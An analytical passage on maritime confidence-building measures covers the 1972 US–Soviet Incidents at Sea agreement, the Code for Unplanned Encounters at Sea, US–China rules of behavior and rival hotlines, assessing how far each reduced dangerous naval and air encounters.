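Even an official count depends on what captains choose to report. The U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (March 2022) warned commands that they were under-reporting incidents with Russia. It explained that an encounter a command considers safe and professional may still break the agreement. It said commands should report doubtful cases because gaps in the reports weaken the American position at the annual consultations. A navy that follows such an order will record more violations even if the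 other side's captains behave as before.

The new channel for complaints would, if anything, have raised the number of reports in the 1970s. If reports fell anyway, dangerous encounters may have fallen even more. But this holds only if the same people counted in the same way before and after 1972, and nobody has shown that they did for the reported fall from 100 to 40.

### Détente, parity and cautious admirals

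The agreement was one of nearly a dozen that the two governments signed at the Moscow summit. The summit took place at the height of détente, the easing of tension between them in the early 1970s. Better relations could have made encounters between the navies less dangerous even without the agreement's rules.

Incidents did not fall simply because the fleets met less often. The first serious test came during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides. Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them and gives the agreement part of the credit. The case is not conclusive, because both governments had other good reasons to avoid a naval battle that month.

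Changes in the Soviet fleet are harder to rule out. Redden and Saunders explain that by the early 1970s, Soviet spy ships worked off both American coasts, where the U.S. Navy could harass them just as Soviet ships harassed American ones. The Soviet merchant fleet was also growing, and the Soviet navy could not protect it everywhere. A Soviet captain who pressed an American ship in one ocean now had reason to expect the same treatment of a Soviet ship in another. In the captains' game, this made pressing less tempting and made the encounter closer to a coordination problem.

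Soviet admirals might have restrained their captains even without the agreement, since they did not need American consent to order inexperienced officers to keep their distance. The lull of 1968–69 gives this view some support, because it came before the agreement and Redden and Saunders count American complaints among its causes. But that lull lasted little more than a year, while the calmer period after 1972 lasted at least a decade by Winkler's account. Most plausibly, the new balance between the fleets gave both sides a reason for restraint, and the agreement defined what restraint meant and helped it last.

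Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, judges the agreement less favorably. Zhang concludes from American records of the negotiations that each government mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy and tactics, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. The exclusion of submarines fits this view. But even when tension remains high, crews are safer if two hostile navies stop aiming their guns at each other.

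### The annual review after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended détente and tested whether the agreement had depended on it. In April 1980 the American landing ship *Harlan County* went to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more by the end of the month. The annual review was due to start in Moscow on 12 May, and Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing it.

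A legal adviser, M.J. Cifrino, argued against postponing the annual review on two grounds. The Soviet Union might claim that a postponement breached the agreement and demand to renegotiate it. The review was also the proper place to complain about violations, so violations were a poor reason to cancel it. Cifrino won, and the delegation went to Moscow. The first argument depended on the agreement being binding. Under a voluntary code, the Americans could have skipped a year without anyone accusing them of a breach, and the meeting might not have survived.

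The Americans did cut back on hospitality. They declined lavish social events outside Moscow, and their Soviet hosts complained that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet delegation had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 it visited the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia. The professional talks remained cordial through 1983.

The review meetings also changed what ships and aircraft did, if Lehman's account is right. Three weeks after the 1983 review, he said that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans would raise it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". He also said that the U.S. Navy had changed its procedures after Soviet officers objected to how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers during exercises. This second claim is more convincing because he was reporting a concession by his own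 side.

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The U.S. Navy protested under the agreement's procedure. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out", and said the Soviets did stop. At the 1984 review, American delegates found the Soviets very conciliatory and open about their conduct.

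This is good evidence that the agreement worked as an information channel, because the navies kept using it when relations were at their worst and both adjusted their conduct afterwards. It is also some evidence for a norm, since Soviet officers apparently didn't claim a right to harass the searchers. But the Soviet Navy may have been protecting its own interests more than acting on a belief in safe seamanship. Captain Edward Melanson, a member of the American delegation, thought it valued the agreement because no other Soviet service dealt directly with its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders add that the prestige of this may have helped the navy compete for money at home. Soviet admirals who wanted to keep that privilege would have had a reason to discipline captains who endangered it.

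Soviet compliance was far from complete. In August 1979, before the invasion of Afghanistan, Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on two American destroyers in the Black Sea, according to Aceves's *Diplomacy at Sea* (1993). The agreement explicitly forbids simulated attacks, so vague drafting does not excuse the violation. In February 1984, during a period that American delegates remembered as conciliatory, Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the destroyer *David R. Ray* near Novorossiysk, and a Soviet helicopter came within thirty feet of its deck. Both episodes took place in the Black Sea, where the two countries' disagreements went beyond how ships and aircraft should be handled.

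### The Black Sea collisions of 1988

On 12 February 1988 the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed into waters the Soviet Union claimed off the Crimean peninsula. The crew of a Soviet frigate radioed the *Caron* that they had orders to prevent a violation of the border and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". The *Caron*'s crew replied that they were exercising the right of innocent passage, which allows a foreign ship to cross another state's coastal waters if it does not threaten that state.

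Shortly after ten o'clock local time, two Soviet frigates struck the two American ships within minutes of each other. The *Caron* lost some paint. The frigate *Bezzavetny* came within fifty feet of the *Yorktown* and turned into it, damaging the *Yorktown*'s hull and two missile launch canisters. The *Bezzavetny* lost an anchor. The American ships kept going and left Soviet waters more than an hour later. Soviet officers recalled that nobody on their bridge had put on a life jacket, despite an order to, and that American sailors stood on deck waving and taking pictures.

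The collisions were not the kind of accident that the 1972 agreement was meant to prevent. The Central Intelligence Agency judged that the Soviet leadership had almost certainly approved the challenge, perhaps because it expected minor collisions to look firm but measured. Better signals or training would not have prevented them, because the captains were obeying orders.

The *Caron* reported an "IncSea violation", but the agreement probably did not apply. It covered conduct on and over the high seas, and the *Caron* was 10.5 nautical miles from the coast when the frigate hit it, inside the 12 miles that Moscow claimed as territorial waters. The United States claimed only 3 miles for itself, but a Navy lawyer told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the country would accept 12 if the coastal state allowed innocent passage. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that the voyage had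 tested the right of passage, not the extent of Soviet waters. If the ships were inside those waters, the dispute was about the law on passage through territorial waters, not conduct on the high seas.

The two sides disagreed sharply about that law. Soviet rules of 1983 allowed foreign warships to pass only along certain routes in the Baltic, the Sea of Okhotsk and the Sea of Japan, and designated no routes in the Black Sea. The United States replied that the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a state prescribe routes only for the safety of navigation. State Department lawyers then discovered that the English text of the convention allows this "where necessary having regard to the safety of navigation", but the Russian text refers to necessity and to safety separately. Soviet lawyers could therefore argue that national security was a sufficient reason.

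The American case was also weak, because passage is not innocent if a ship collects information at the expense of the coastal state's security, and unnamed Pentagon officials said the voyage was partly meant to gather intelligence on Soviet defenses. The U.S. government denied this.

The two governments needed two new documents to settle the dispute. In June 1989 their militaries signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covered lasers, interference with command networks and accidental entry into the other's territory, but did not change navigation rights. In September 1989 the two foreign ministers signed a joint interpretation of the law. It gave all warships the right of innocent passage without notice or permission, and it required a coastal state that doubted a ship's purpose to ask for an explanation first. Moscow promised to change its rules, and Washington said it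 no longer had any reason to send warships through Soviet waters to assert that right. According to Aceves, no American warship entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea after that.

According to the State Department, Moscow began to negotiate seriously only after the collisions. The episode therefore shows the limits of the 1972 norm, not that it had failed. The agreement could restrain captains where both governments accepted that the other's ships had a right to be there, but not where one government wanted to drive the other's ships out, because the two then had no shared interest for the rules to protect.

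### NATO copies and the return of close passes

Other NATO countries had meanwhile begun to sign their own agreements with Moscow. SIPRI's *Security at Sea* (1990) reprints Britain's from 1986 and West Germany's from 1988. By 2023 Russia had such agreements with 12 NATO members (Anthony, Su and Saalman, *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, 2023). Their navies seem to have thought the text useful, since so many governments copied it, although signing required little of them.

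Britain and Russia revised their own incidents at sea agreement in 2021, although relations were already poor, and adjusted the safe operating distances to allow for modern weapons. In the same month that the British government presented the change, Russian aircraft and warships confronted a British destroyer near Crimea. The agreement offered a way to discuss the confrontation in private, but journalists were on board the destroyer, so the dispute became public at once. Anthony and colleagues consider such publicity a problem because it makes backing down harder for governments.

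Russian forces resumed close passes after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In April 2016, two Su-24 attack aircraft flew repeatedly at low altitude past the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. Winkler, writing soon afterwards, considered this a rare lapse in the agreement's 44-year record. At the annual review on 8 June, the Americans complained that such behavior was "just not helpful", their navy chief told Stars and Stripes (2016). According to the Naval Institute's list of incidents, a Russian frigate maneuvered dangerously close to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* during flight operations on 17 June, and the same frigate came within 150 yards of an American cruiser on 30 June.

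In the years that followed, an Su-24 passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots, and a Russian fighter came within five feet of an American surveillance plane over the Black Sea. In June 2019 the cruiser *Chancellorsville* had to maneuver to avoid a Russian warship. These are American reports, and a list of incidents can't show whether encounters became more dangerous on average. Still, harassment continued within days of a review in 2016, whereas by Lehman's account it had stopped after a review in 1983.

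The meetings continued through a period in which the norm had much less effect on Russian pilots. American and Russian delegations met in Newport in July 2017 and, as the U.S. Navy announced, in Moscow a year later. They met again in Washington in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). They did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, but resumed in Moscow in May 2021. By then the agreement may have served Russia partly as cover, since its navy could reaffirm the rules at each meeting while its aircraft continued to break them.

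Russian officials instead blamed unclear rules. In 2016 Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defense committee of the Russian parliament, complained that the agreement didn't specify how closely ships and aircraft could approach, the same objection the Soviets had raised in 1972. A deputy foreign minister suggested in 2017 that the two countries could update the text. Neither official claimed a right to ignore the rules, so some trace of the norm remained. The United States could easily have tested whether Moscow meant it. Moss thought it might be time for fixed distances, partly because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure, and partly because an American captain who mistakes a low pass for an attack has standing orders to defend the ship.

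On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the U.S. Navy was still telling its commands to collect violations for the next consultations. Winkler argued that year that the 1972 negotiators had made the agreement for such times, when one side might mistake a crew's error for an act of war. But no consultation took place in 2022. In March 2023, Anthony and colleagues still listed the May 2021 meeting as the most recent. That month, a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea.

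## Did the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea change how Chinese and American forces meet?

On 5 December 2013 a Chinese warship cut in front of the American cruiser *Cowpens* in the South China Sea, and the cruiser had to turn sharply to avoid a collision. *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014) reports that the Chinese ship was trying to keep the *Cowpens* away from the aircraft carrier *Liaoning*. Washington and Beijing had held regular talks on safety at sea since 1998, but they had no equivalent of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement. In April 2014 both navies endorsed the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Crews talked to each other more readily afterwards, and dangerous encounters became rarer for several years. The code probably explains much of the improvement in communication. It explains less of the decline in dangerous encounters, which had partly begun before the code existed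 and reversed while both navies still endorsed it.

### What 21 navies endorsed in Qingdao

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a naval forum held every two years, had discussed such a code since 2000. In 2012 China was the only member to reject the text, according to *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014). Chinese officers reportedly objected to the word "code" because it sounded to them like law. The version the navies endorsed in Qingdao on 22 April 2014 kept the word, but three passages describe the document as voluntary or not legally binding.

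China also had a broader objection. Townshend and Medcalf's *Shifting waters*, a study for Australia's Lowy Institute based on more than 50 interviews, explains that Chinese officials used to want "strategic trust" before any confidence-building measures. Western governments wanted the measures because trust was missing. President Xi Jinping dropped China's condition in mid-2013. That June he proposed new talks on two such measures to President Barack Obama, and Chinese analysts said he then ordered military leaders to pursue them with other countries in the region. China had therefore decided that it wanted such rules before it endorsed the code, and that decision, rather than the code itself, could explain some of its later compliance.

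The code leaves much to the captain's judgment. *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), which prints the English text beside a Japanese translation, contains no minimum distance between ships. Captains should judge what distance is safe based on visibility, traffic, weather, both ships' maneuverability, crew training and the other ship's apparent intentions. A safe speed is one that lets a ship stop in time. For radio calls, the code specifies English, a calling channel, a fixed order for each message and a vocabulary of standard signals. Captains may tell the other ship their own ship's position and what it is about to do, but they don't have to.

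The code also lists acts that "the prudent commander might generally avoid". These include pointing guns, missiles, torpedo tubes or fire-control radar (the radar that guides weapons to a target) at the other side, and firing flares or other objects toward it except in distress. The list also includes shining lights into a bridge or cockpit, using lasers harmfully, and performing aerobatics or simulated attacks near ships. Much of this resembles the 1972 agreement, but that agreement forbids simulated attacks, while the code only advises against them.

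The code applies to warships, naval support ships, submarines and naval aircraft, including drones. It doesn't apply to coast guards or to China's maritime militia, fishing boats whose crews also work for the state. An encounter counts as unplanned when the two sides "meet casually or unexpectedly". For planned contacts, crews should use whatever procedures their governments have agreed on.

The code also does not define where "at sea" is. gCaptain reported that Xu Hongmeng, a Chinese vice admiral, said in Qingdao that the code would not affect conduct in the disputed waters of the East and South China Seas. A Pentagon spokesman said the following year that it applied "regardless of any territorial claims", according to Marine Link's *Despite Agreements, U.S.-China Naval Risks Linger* (2015). The two navies may therefore have disagreed from the start about whether the code covered the waters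 where they were most likely to need it.

### The memorandum and its rules for aircraft

In August 2014, four months after the Qingdao meeting, a Chinese fighter came within 9 meters of an American P-8 patrol plane near Hainan Island, showed its weapons and rolled over the plane. According to The National Interest's *MOUs*, this incident pushed the US government to get an agreement with China before a summit that November.

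The American and Chinese defense ministries signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (US Department of Defense, 2014) on 10 November. Its opening cites both the code and the international collision regulations. The memorandum covers only American and Chinese forces, but it isn't limited to chance meetings. According to the analyst Bonnie Glaser, it applies anywhere the two countries' naval ships and military aircraft might meet, and it has no penalties.

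Rules for meetings between aircraft took ten months longer. Officials signed them in Beijing and Washington on 15 and 18 September 2015, according to the supplement to the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior for Safety* (2015). Mark Valencia, a scholar at a Chinese institute for South China Sea studies, called the result an unenforceable "agreement to disagree" in The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). Pilots should follow the rules "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements". That wording gives a pilot whose mission is to frighten off a surveillance plane an excuse to ignore almost any of the rules.

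Valencia also quotes a sentence on the warning areas that each side declares around its activities. It says that the other side should not interfere there, but also that military ships and aircraft always enjoy freedom of navigation and overflight. Each government could agree to that sentence without giving up its own view of the law. The annex's instruction that aircrew avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures" reappears in the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Guidelines for Air Military Encounters*.

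The two documents together cover some kinds of encounter much better than others.

| Encounter | Code of April 2014 | US–China memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese warships meet by chance | Covered | Covered |
| China sends a warship to shadow or block an American one | Left to other procedures | Covered |
| China sends a fighter to intercept an American plane | Left to other procedures | Covered in detail since September 2015 |
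| Chinese and allied navies meet by chance | Covered | Not covered |
| Chinese coast guard or militia boats are involved | Not covered | Not covered |

### Drills, radio calls and a unit that speaks English

Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the U.S. Navy, said in Qingdao that the real challenge would be applying the code and training officers to use it (U.S. Pacific Fleet, *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea*, 2014). American crews in the region were training within about two weeks (U.S. 7th Fleet, *7th Fleet Ships Emphasize CUES Training*, 2014). In February 2015, a Chinese frigate practiced the code with an American combat ship. The Chinese navy also practiced it with ships from Brunei, Indonesia, Singapore and Australia.

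The American ship *Fort Worth* then used the code with a Chinese warship during a patrol in the South China Sea. According to the U.S. Navy, Admiral Michelle Howard called this a success, but also said that "we had previously agreed with the Chinese" to use the code if they met at sea. The encounter shows that the two crews could use the signals, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do in a tense meeting that nobody had discussed beforehand.

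Change is easier to see on the Chinese side because it started from such a low base. Rear Admiral Yan Zhengming, the head of a Chinese naval academy, said in 2017 that Chinese captains who met American ships in the past "did nothing" because their English was poor and they lacked experience. The South China Morning Post's *China's military deploys English skills during tense maritime encounters* describes a unit aboard the *Liaoning*, named after the code's initials, that specializes in talking to foreign forces. By assigning people to this job, the navy has done more than sign the code. However, the unit also warns foreign ships away, and good English can make those warnings more effective.

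American officers noticed better communication and navigation. One who had served in the South China Sea told Reuters in 2015, "There is a professionalism that we didn't see before." David Shear, a senior Pentagon official, testified to the Senate that September that use of the code had made dangerous miscalculations less likely. The serving officers' remarks are more useful because they were describing specific changes they had seen, while Shear's department had promoted the code and had a reason to call it a success.

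The two sides' arguments also show some sign of a norm. When the United States complained about the fighter that rolled over the P-8, China replied that its pilot had kept a safe distance. China was disputing the facts but accepting that pilots should keep a safe distance. In 2020 the Pentagon accused a Chinese destroyer of violating the code by aiming a laser at another P-8 near Guam, although the code only lists harmful use of lasers among the things a prudent commander might avoid. The American government was treating advice as a rule, which is one way a norm can become stronger.

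### Xi's alarm at the near-misses

Dangerous encounters with American forces became rarer. Townshend and Medcalf count at least five high-risk Chinese intercepts of American surveillance aircraft in 2014, but only one official report of an unprofessional encounter in 2015. Even that one was doubtful. The Diplomat's *No More Dangerous Intercepts for US, China Miltary Aircraft?* (2015) reported that the American crew called the intercept unsafe, but the Pentagon said it had no indication of a near collision. China also reacted mildly when American warships sailed close to islands it claimed in October 2015 and January 2016. American officials said that two Chinese warships followed the first ship at a safe distance and that the second ship received only radio warnings.

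The timing gives little reason to credit the code with reducing dangerous encounters. China endorsed the code in April 2014, but the most dangerous intercept of the year happened in August. Admiral Samuel Locklear, the American commander in the Pacific, said such encounters mostly stopped after talks between the two militaries that same month. The memorandum came three months after those talks, and its air rules more than a year after them.

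Chinese analysts gave Townshend and Medcalf a different explanation. They said the close calls of 2013 and 2014 had alarmed the leadership in Beijing. Xi then made a political decision to prevent escalation, they said, and told the military and coast guard to behave more carefully. Some added that aggressive conduct was damaging China's reputation and driving its neighbors closer to the United States.

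One way to compare the two explanations is to look at conduct the code didn't cover, such as the Chinese coast guard's patrols around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims as the Diaoyu Islands. In 2012 an average of 17 Chinese ships a month entered the waters within 12 nautical miles of the islands. The average fell to 13.8 in 2013, 7.3 in 2014 and 7.9 in 2015. The Chinese and Japanese coast guards also came to stay about 10 nautical miles apart, without any formal talks. The code can't have caused these changes, because it applied to navies and didn't yet exist when they began in late 2013. Chinese experts attribute them to internal guidelines from Xi's government, which reportedly ruled out landings, the use of force and "provocative actions". Obama's statement in April 2014 that the American alliance with Japan covered the islands probably helped too.

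Chinese forces became more careful both where the code applied and where it didn't, so the order from the top explains the change better than the code does. The code could still have made that order easier to carry out, because a captain told to avoid escalation still has to decide what to say to the American destroyer ahead, and the code provides the wording. Townshend and Medcalf take roughly this view, giving most of the credit to the change in Chinese policy.

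They also argue that the restraint served China's larger aims. By August 2015 China had built more than 2,900 acres of new land on disputed reefs in the Spratly Islands. A retired senior Chinese officer told them that confidence-building measures made everyone likely to keep encounters from escalating, so China could keep building on disputed islands and disrupting American military activities nearby. This is close to using a declaration as cover, although the restraint between ships and planes was real. But the building began in late 2013, so the code didn't cause it. At most, the code made Chinese leaders more confident that nobody would use force to stop the building.

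### Warships since 2018

On 30 September 2018 the American destroyer *Decatur* was challenging Chinese claims around Gaven Reef in the Spratly Islands when a Chinese destroyer came within 45 yards, and the *Decatur* turned to avoid it. The ships came dangerously close even though they could communicate well enough. The Chinese crew had warned the *Decatur* by radio, in English, that it would suffer consequences if it didn't change course.

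In a similar encounter on 3 June 2023, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of the American destroyer *Chung-Hoon*, which was sailing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian frigate. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* includes the incident in a wider pattern of unsafe behavior. Oyen (2023), in *US, Chinese warships' near miss hints at troubled diplomatic waters*, connects it with poor relations between the two governments.

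In both cases the United States had sent its ship to exercise a right that China disputes, and China had sent its ship to oppose it. The memorandum covered both meetings, but neither was the casual or unexpected kind that the code describes. Most such voyages pass without a near miss. In October 2026, for example, China announced that it had sent forces to watch an American warship near a disputed shoal and accused the ship of entering the waters illegally, according to gCaptain's *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026). Neither government publishes a regular count of encounters between warships, so outsiders cannot tell whether the near misses involving the *Decatur* and the *Chung-Hoon* were rare exceptions or the worst of many.

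### Air intercepts

The count of risky aircraft intercepts is evidence against the memorandum's effectiveness. The US Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR FACT SHEET* (2023), a summary of the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, counts more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the fall of 2021 and the fall of 2023. That was more than in the previous decade, according to the US Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific*. The average therefore rose from fewer than 18 a year to about 90. The Pentagon alone decided which intercepts were risky. More American flights or more careful reporting could account for some of the rise, but either would have to have changed a great deal to produce a fivefold increase.

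The rules for aircraft had existed for six years when the surge began. If they had created a strong norm, Chinese pilots should have followed them even as relations worsened, or their government should have corrected those who didn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Lives Are at Risk'* reported that the Pentagon instead described a "centralized and concerted campaign" to coerce the United States. On that account, the pilots were following orders, like the Soviet captains in the Black Sea in 1988. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts of their own aircraft after President Joe Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023. The rules were the same before and after that meeting. As in 2014, Beijing's aims seem to have changed.

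China also intercepted the aircraft of American allies, to which the memorandum doesn't apply. The Pentagon counted around 100 cases of risky behavior toward allies and partners in the same two years. Australia said a Chinese fighter released flares within 30 meters of one of its patrol planes over the South China Sea in February 2025. Japan said a fighter from a Chinese carrier came within 45 meters of one of its patrol planes over the Pacific that June. A year later, Chinese state television broadcast footage of the *Liaoning* carrier group's encounters with Japanese ships and planes, which China described as provocations and said its forces had warned off (Wei, 2026, *China says it warned off multiple Japanese 'provocations' during carrier drills*).

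The Philippines has reported similar treatment. *China fires flares at unarmed PCG aircraft over Kalayaan* (Sarabia, 2026) gives the Philippine Coast Guard's account that Chinese forces fired several flares toward one of its planes that September. The code lists firing flares toward an aircraft among the acts to avoid, but it did not apply because a coast guard plane isn't a naval aircraft. In October, according to Manila, a Chinese fighter repeatedly flew close to a Philippine military aircraft on patrol (CNA, 2026, *China, Philippines trade accusations over South China Sea aircraft encounter*). China said the Philippine aircraft had entered the airspace illegally.

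The memorandum, which protects American planes but not allied ones, may not have shifted pressure onto the allies. China was already intercepting allied planes when it was intercepting American ones most often, and it has a simpler reason to be more careful with the United States, which is much stronger than the Philippines.

### Coast guards and militia

The code applies only to naval ships and aircraft. *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* (Ton, 2017) counts this as a weakness because most maritime incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law enforcement. In May 2014, within weeks of the Qingdao meeting, China sent an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed. About 80 Chinese military, law enforcement and fishing vessels escorted the rig, and they rammed Vietnamese coast guard ships and fired water cannon at them.

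The code didn't cause China to shift pressure from its navy to its coast guard, although it looks that way. If it had, coast guard pressure should have increased after April 2014 as naval pressure fell. After mid-2014, the Chinese coast guard largely avoided clashes with other governments' ships for a time, but it continued to ram fishing boats or fire water cannon at them. Its expansion also started long before the code. It had 21 large ships in 2004 and 95 in 2015, and its regular patrols of disputed waters date from 2006 and 2007. China prefers these ships partly because their white-painted hulls make it harder to accuse China of military intimidation. The code left out coast guard ships, which China already preferred to use, and this omission probably made it easier for China to agree.

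The lack of rules for coast guards mattered more as clashes with the Philippines grew worse. On 11 August 2025, a Chinese navy destroyer collided with a Chinese coast guard ship near Scarborough Shoal while both were chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel. In December 2026, the Chinese coast guard used water cannon on a Philippine cutter to keep it away from a Chinese research ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Coast Guard Water-Cannons a Philippine Cutter off Luzon* (2026). Prétat (2026), in *Expect A More Dangerous Asia*, argues that Beijing is speeding up its efforts to bend and break the rules in Asian waters. Obama and Xi had promised in 2015 to develop standards of conduct for coast guards, but six years later there were still none, even though the text would have been easy to write with the navies' code as a model.

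### Rules for chance meetings, and meetings that nobody left to chance

Valencia objects that most encounters between American and Chinese forces are "not unplanned, unexpected or unintentional". American ships and planes go to watch the Chinese coast, and China sends its own to make them leave. The two countries disagree about what foreign militaries may do in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and in which that state controls fishing and minerals. The United States holds that they may operate and gather intelligence there, but China objects to such surveillance. A rule about radio frequencies can't resolve this disagreement, and neither side intended it to.

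Pedrozo, whose account of the American-Soviet incidents appeared in 2012, used that history to argue against a similar agreement with China. The Soviet navy operated around the world, so the Soviet Union needed freedom of navigation almost as much as the United States did. China wanted foreign forces out of its nearby waters, so it did not share the interest that had made the 1972 agreement work. Dangerous maneuvers already broke the collision regulations, and Pedrozo saw no reason China would obey a second set of rules when it ignored the first. Pedrozo also feared that China would use an agreement to press for an end to American surveillance, and that signing one would treat the Chinese navy as the equal of the Soviet navy.

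The record since 2014 supports some of this. China reportedly held up the air rules by insisting that the United States stop its surveillance flights. The argument about status was also at least partly right. Zhou (2015), in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, welcomed the memorandum partly because it put the two militaries on an equal level although China's lagged well behind. Pedrozo would also have predicted the intercepts of 2021 to 2023. But the United States did not give up its flights to get the memorandum, and the text preserves the American legal position. Washington gave up less than Pedrozo feared, perhaps because the two sides promised so little.

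Defenders of the code answer that it was only ever meant to prevent accidents. An American Pacific Fleet official said so in 2014 and conceded that the code would not stop anyone who set out to make trouble, gCaptain reported. This defense is fair, and it applies to planned encounters too, since they can also end in accidents. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter went up to intercept an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan, but presumably nobody planned the collision that followed, in which the Chinese pilot died. Two captains who both refuse to back down may still want to avoid hitting each other, and each is safer if the other understands "I am turning to port". The benefit is hard to measure. Thirteen years passed between the 2001 collision and the code without another like it, so the lack of one since then is weak evidence that the code works.

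Better evidence would have to come from the two militaries. They met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 and reviewed how they had carried out the memorandum that year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The Chinese announcement describes the talks as "candid, pragmatic and constructive" but does not give the number of incidents.

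## Do rivals use their hotlines and notices when tension is high?

When tension is high, rivals keep sending routine notices more reliably than they answer emergency calls or hold regular meetings. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, through several military confrontations. China refused a call from the American defense secretary in 2023, right after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The Moscow–Washington hotline has a better record than the lines to Beijing, but the leaders who used it in a crisis usually had other ways to talk.

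### What a call, a notice and a meeting can tell a rival

Rivals can use a hotline to explain a military movement while it is happening. On 8 June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbors, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, apparently in error. President Lyndon Johnson ordered planes from the carrier *Saratoga* to the scene and told Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. Otherwise, the Soviets could have seen the planes on radar flying toward a war zone and not known why.

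A notice describes a plan in advance, so it can include the date when tanks are due back at their barracks. Satellite photos of the tanks leaving can't show that. In February 2022, Russia and Belarus said that their joint exercise would end on the 20th. That day Belarus announced that the exercise would continue, and four days later Russia invaded Ukraine. The missed date was a warning, though Western governments already had plenty of others.

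Regular meetings mostly deal with past incidents. Officers review them, hear how the other side saw them, and get to know the people they may need to call one day. The annual American-Soviet naval review did all of this.

A government that is planning an attack also has good reason to call it an exercise, so a notice can be false. It can still be informative if genuine exercises usually come with one. Suppose that when a rival's divisions leave their barracks, there is a 1% chance that they are preparing an attack. The rival announces 95% of its genuine exercises, and would disguise an attack with a false notice half the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the divisions move without a notice, the chance of an attack is

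(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 9%.

If there is a notice, the chance is about 0.5%. But if the rival is careless and announces only half of its genuine exercises, the chance is 1% with or without a notice, so the other side learns nothing from the notices. A missing notice is alarming only if the rival normally sends them, so the rival has to make a habit of sending them before the crisis.

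### The Moscow–Washington line

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Nikita Khrushchev's first offer of a settlement. The crisis led the two governments to set up the hotline the following year, according to The Watch, a military journal. It opened on 30 August 1963 as a pair of teleprinters. Each side wrote in its own language, so translators could work from a text and leaders had time to think before they replied. Operators sent test messages every hour to keep the line working.

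The 1967 war was the hotline's first major test. Kosygin sent the first message on 5 June, and he and Johnson exchanged about twenty in six days. Some raised the tension. On 10 June, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would act, including militarily, if Israel didn't stop. Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria and replied that Washington was pressing Israel to accept a ceasefire. A ceasefire took effect that day. The hotline let each leader answer within hours, but both wanted to stay out of the war and might have done so through their ambassadors without it.

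Leaders also used the hotline when relations were very poor. On 28 December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used it to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied the next day that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet troops. Carter considered this a lie, and the exchange made relations worse. The hotline still worked as designed, since each side quickly learned what the other claimed.

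In October 1973, however, Brezhnev threatened in a letter to send troops to Egypt. The Soviet ambassador read the letter to Henry Kissinger over an ordinary telephone, and the United States put its forces around the world on higher alert. Brezhnev could have used the hotline but chose the ambassador, which suggests the hotline was convenient but not essential.

The teleprinter printed a message whether or not the other leader wanted to talk. Later systems often lacked this advantage, since a telephone call fails if nobody picks up.

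### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China began their regular talks on safety at sea after a standoff in the Yellow Sea in October 1994. According to Shimodaira's *Measures to Enhance Maritime Safety*, American planes from the carrier *Kitty Hawk* tracked a Chinese nuclear submarine, China sent two fighters, and the confrontation lasted nearly 70 hours. The agreement that followed in January 1998 provided for annual meetings, working groups and special meetings. It was modeled on the American-Soviet agreement of 1972 but left out the rules of conduct, so officers could discuss an incident but had no shared standard for judging it.

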